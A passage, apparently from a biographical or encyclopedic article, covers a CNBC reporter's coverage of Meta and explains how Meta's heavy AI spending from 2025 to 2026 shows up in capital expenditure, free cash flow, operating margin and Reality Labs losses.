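At CNBC, Vanian has covered quarterly results at Meta, Snap, Pinterest and Reddit, which all depend on advertising. He has also covered product changes, such as the Friends tab that Facebook introduced in March 2025 to show posts from friends. The tab was a small step back from recommending strangers' posts, a practice he and Kahn had described in 2022.

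On 14 May 2025, CNBC published a story about technology companies putting AI products ahead of research and safety, apparently written by Vanian with Hayden Field and Jennifer Elias. Meta was under commercial pressure that spring. Witman (2026) recounted in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that its Llama 4 models had a lukewarm reception in April, and that Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice. They included Alexandr Wang, the co-founder of Scale AI, whom he then hired to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg was prepared to rebuild the AI team from scratch, so in Meta's case the pressure to compete led to a new research group as well as new products, though this is little evidence of how the company treated safety.

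### How AI spending reaches investors

Vanian also covered Meta's spending forecast in July 2025 and Reality Labs' losses that October, both drawn from the company's earnings reports. Earnings reports show a company's ambitions alongside their cost, and AI spending appears in them in more than one place.

It shows up first as capital expenditure, the money Meta spends on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. In July, Meta raised the bottom of its 2025 forecast from $64 billion to $66 billion and kept the top at $72 billion. The midpoint was about $30 billion more than Meta had spent in 2024. In October, Meta (2025) raised the bottom again, to $70 billion, and warned that spending would grow by a "notably larger" amount in 2026.

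When a company pays for a data centre, its cash falls at once, but it subtracts the cost from its profit gradually, as depreciation, over the years of use. Meta's results for July to September 2025 show the effect on cash. Its operations brought in $30.0 billion in cash, up from $24.7 billion a year earlier, but free cash flow, the amount left after capital expenditure, fell from $15.5 billion to $10.6 billion.

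By the third quarter of 2026, the effect on profit was much larger, as the results from Meta (2026) show:

| July to September | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.6 billion | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Costs and expenses | $23.2 billion | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion |
| Operating income | $17.4 billion | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Operating margin | 43% | 40% | 20% |

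The reports list Reality Labs separately. In the third quarter of 2025 it had $470 million in revenue and an operating loss of $4.43 billion, almost the same loss as a year earlier. Over the same period, Meta's capital expenditure more than doubled to $19.4 billion because of spending on AI.

Meta's shares fell after the October report. Its net income had dropped by 83%, mostly because of a one-time tax charge of $15.9 billion that had nothing to do with AI. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* said that investors doubted Zuckerberg's judgement about AI because of a "scarring" misuse of money on the metaverse at Reality Labs. Morningstar itself thought the shares were undervalued.

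Debra Aho Williamson of the research firm Sonata Insights told Newsday that a 26% rise in revenue clearly showed that AI was improving Meta's advertising. AI probably helped, since the average price of an advertisement rose by 10%. But Meta also had 8% more daily users and showed 14% more advertisements, so AI does not account for all of the growth. Better advertising also doesn't show whether the much larger sums for superintelligence will pay off.

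Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025, and by October 2026 the company expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion that year. According to Witman, chief financial officer Susan Li warned Wang at the end of 2025 that if the new AI model failed, it would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta released that model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October 2026. Nine days later it reported the 37% fall in operating income, which Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributed to billions of dollars in legal settlements as well as to AI.
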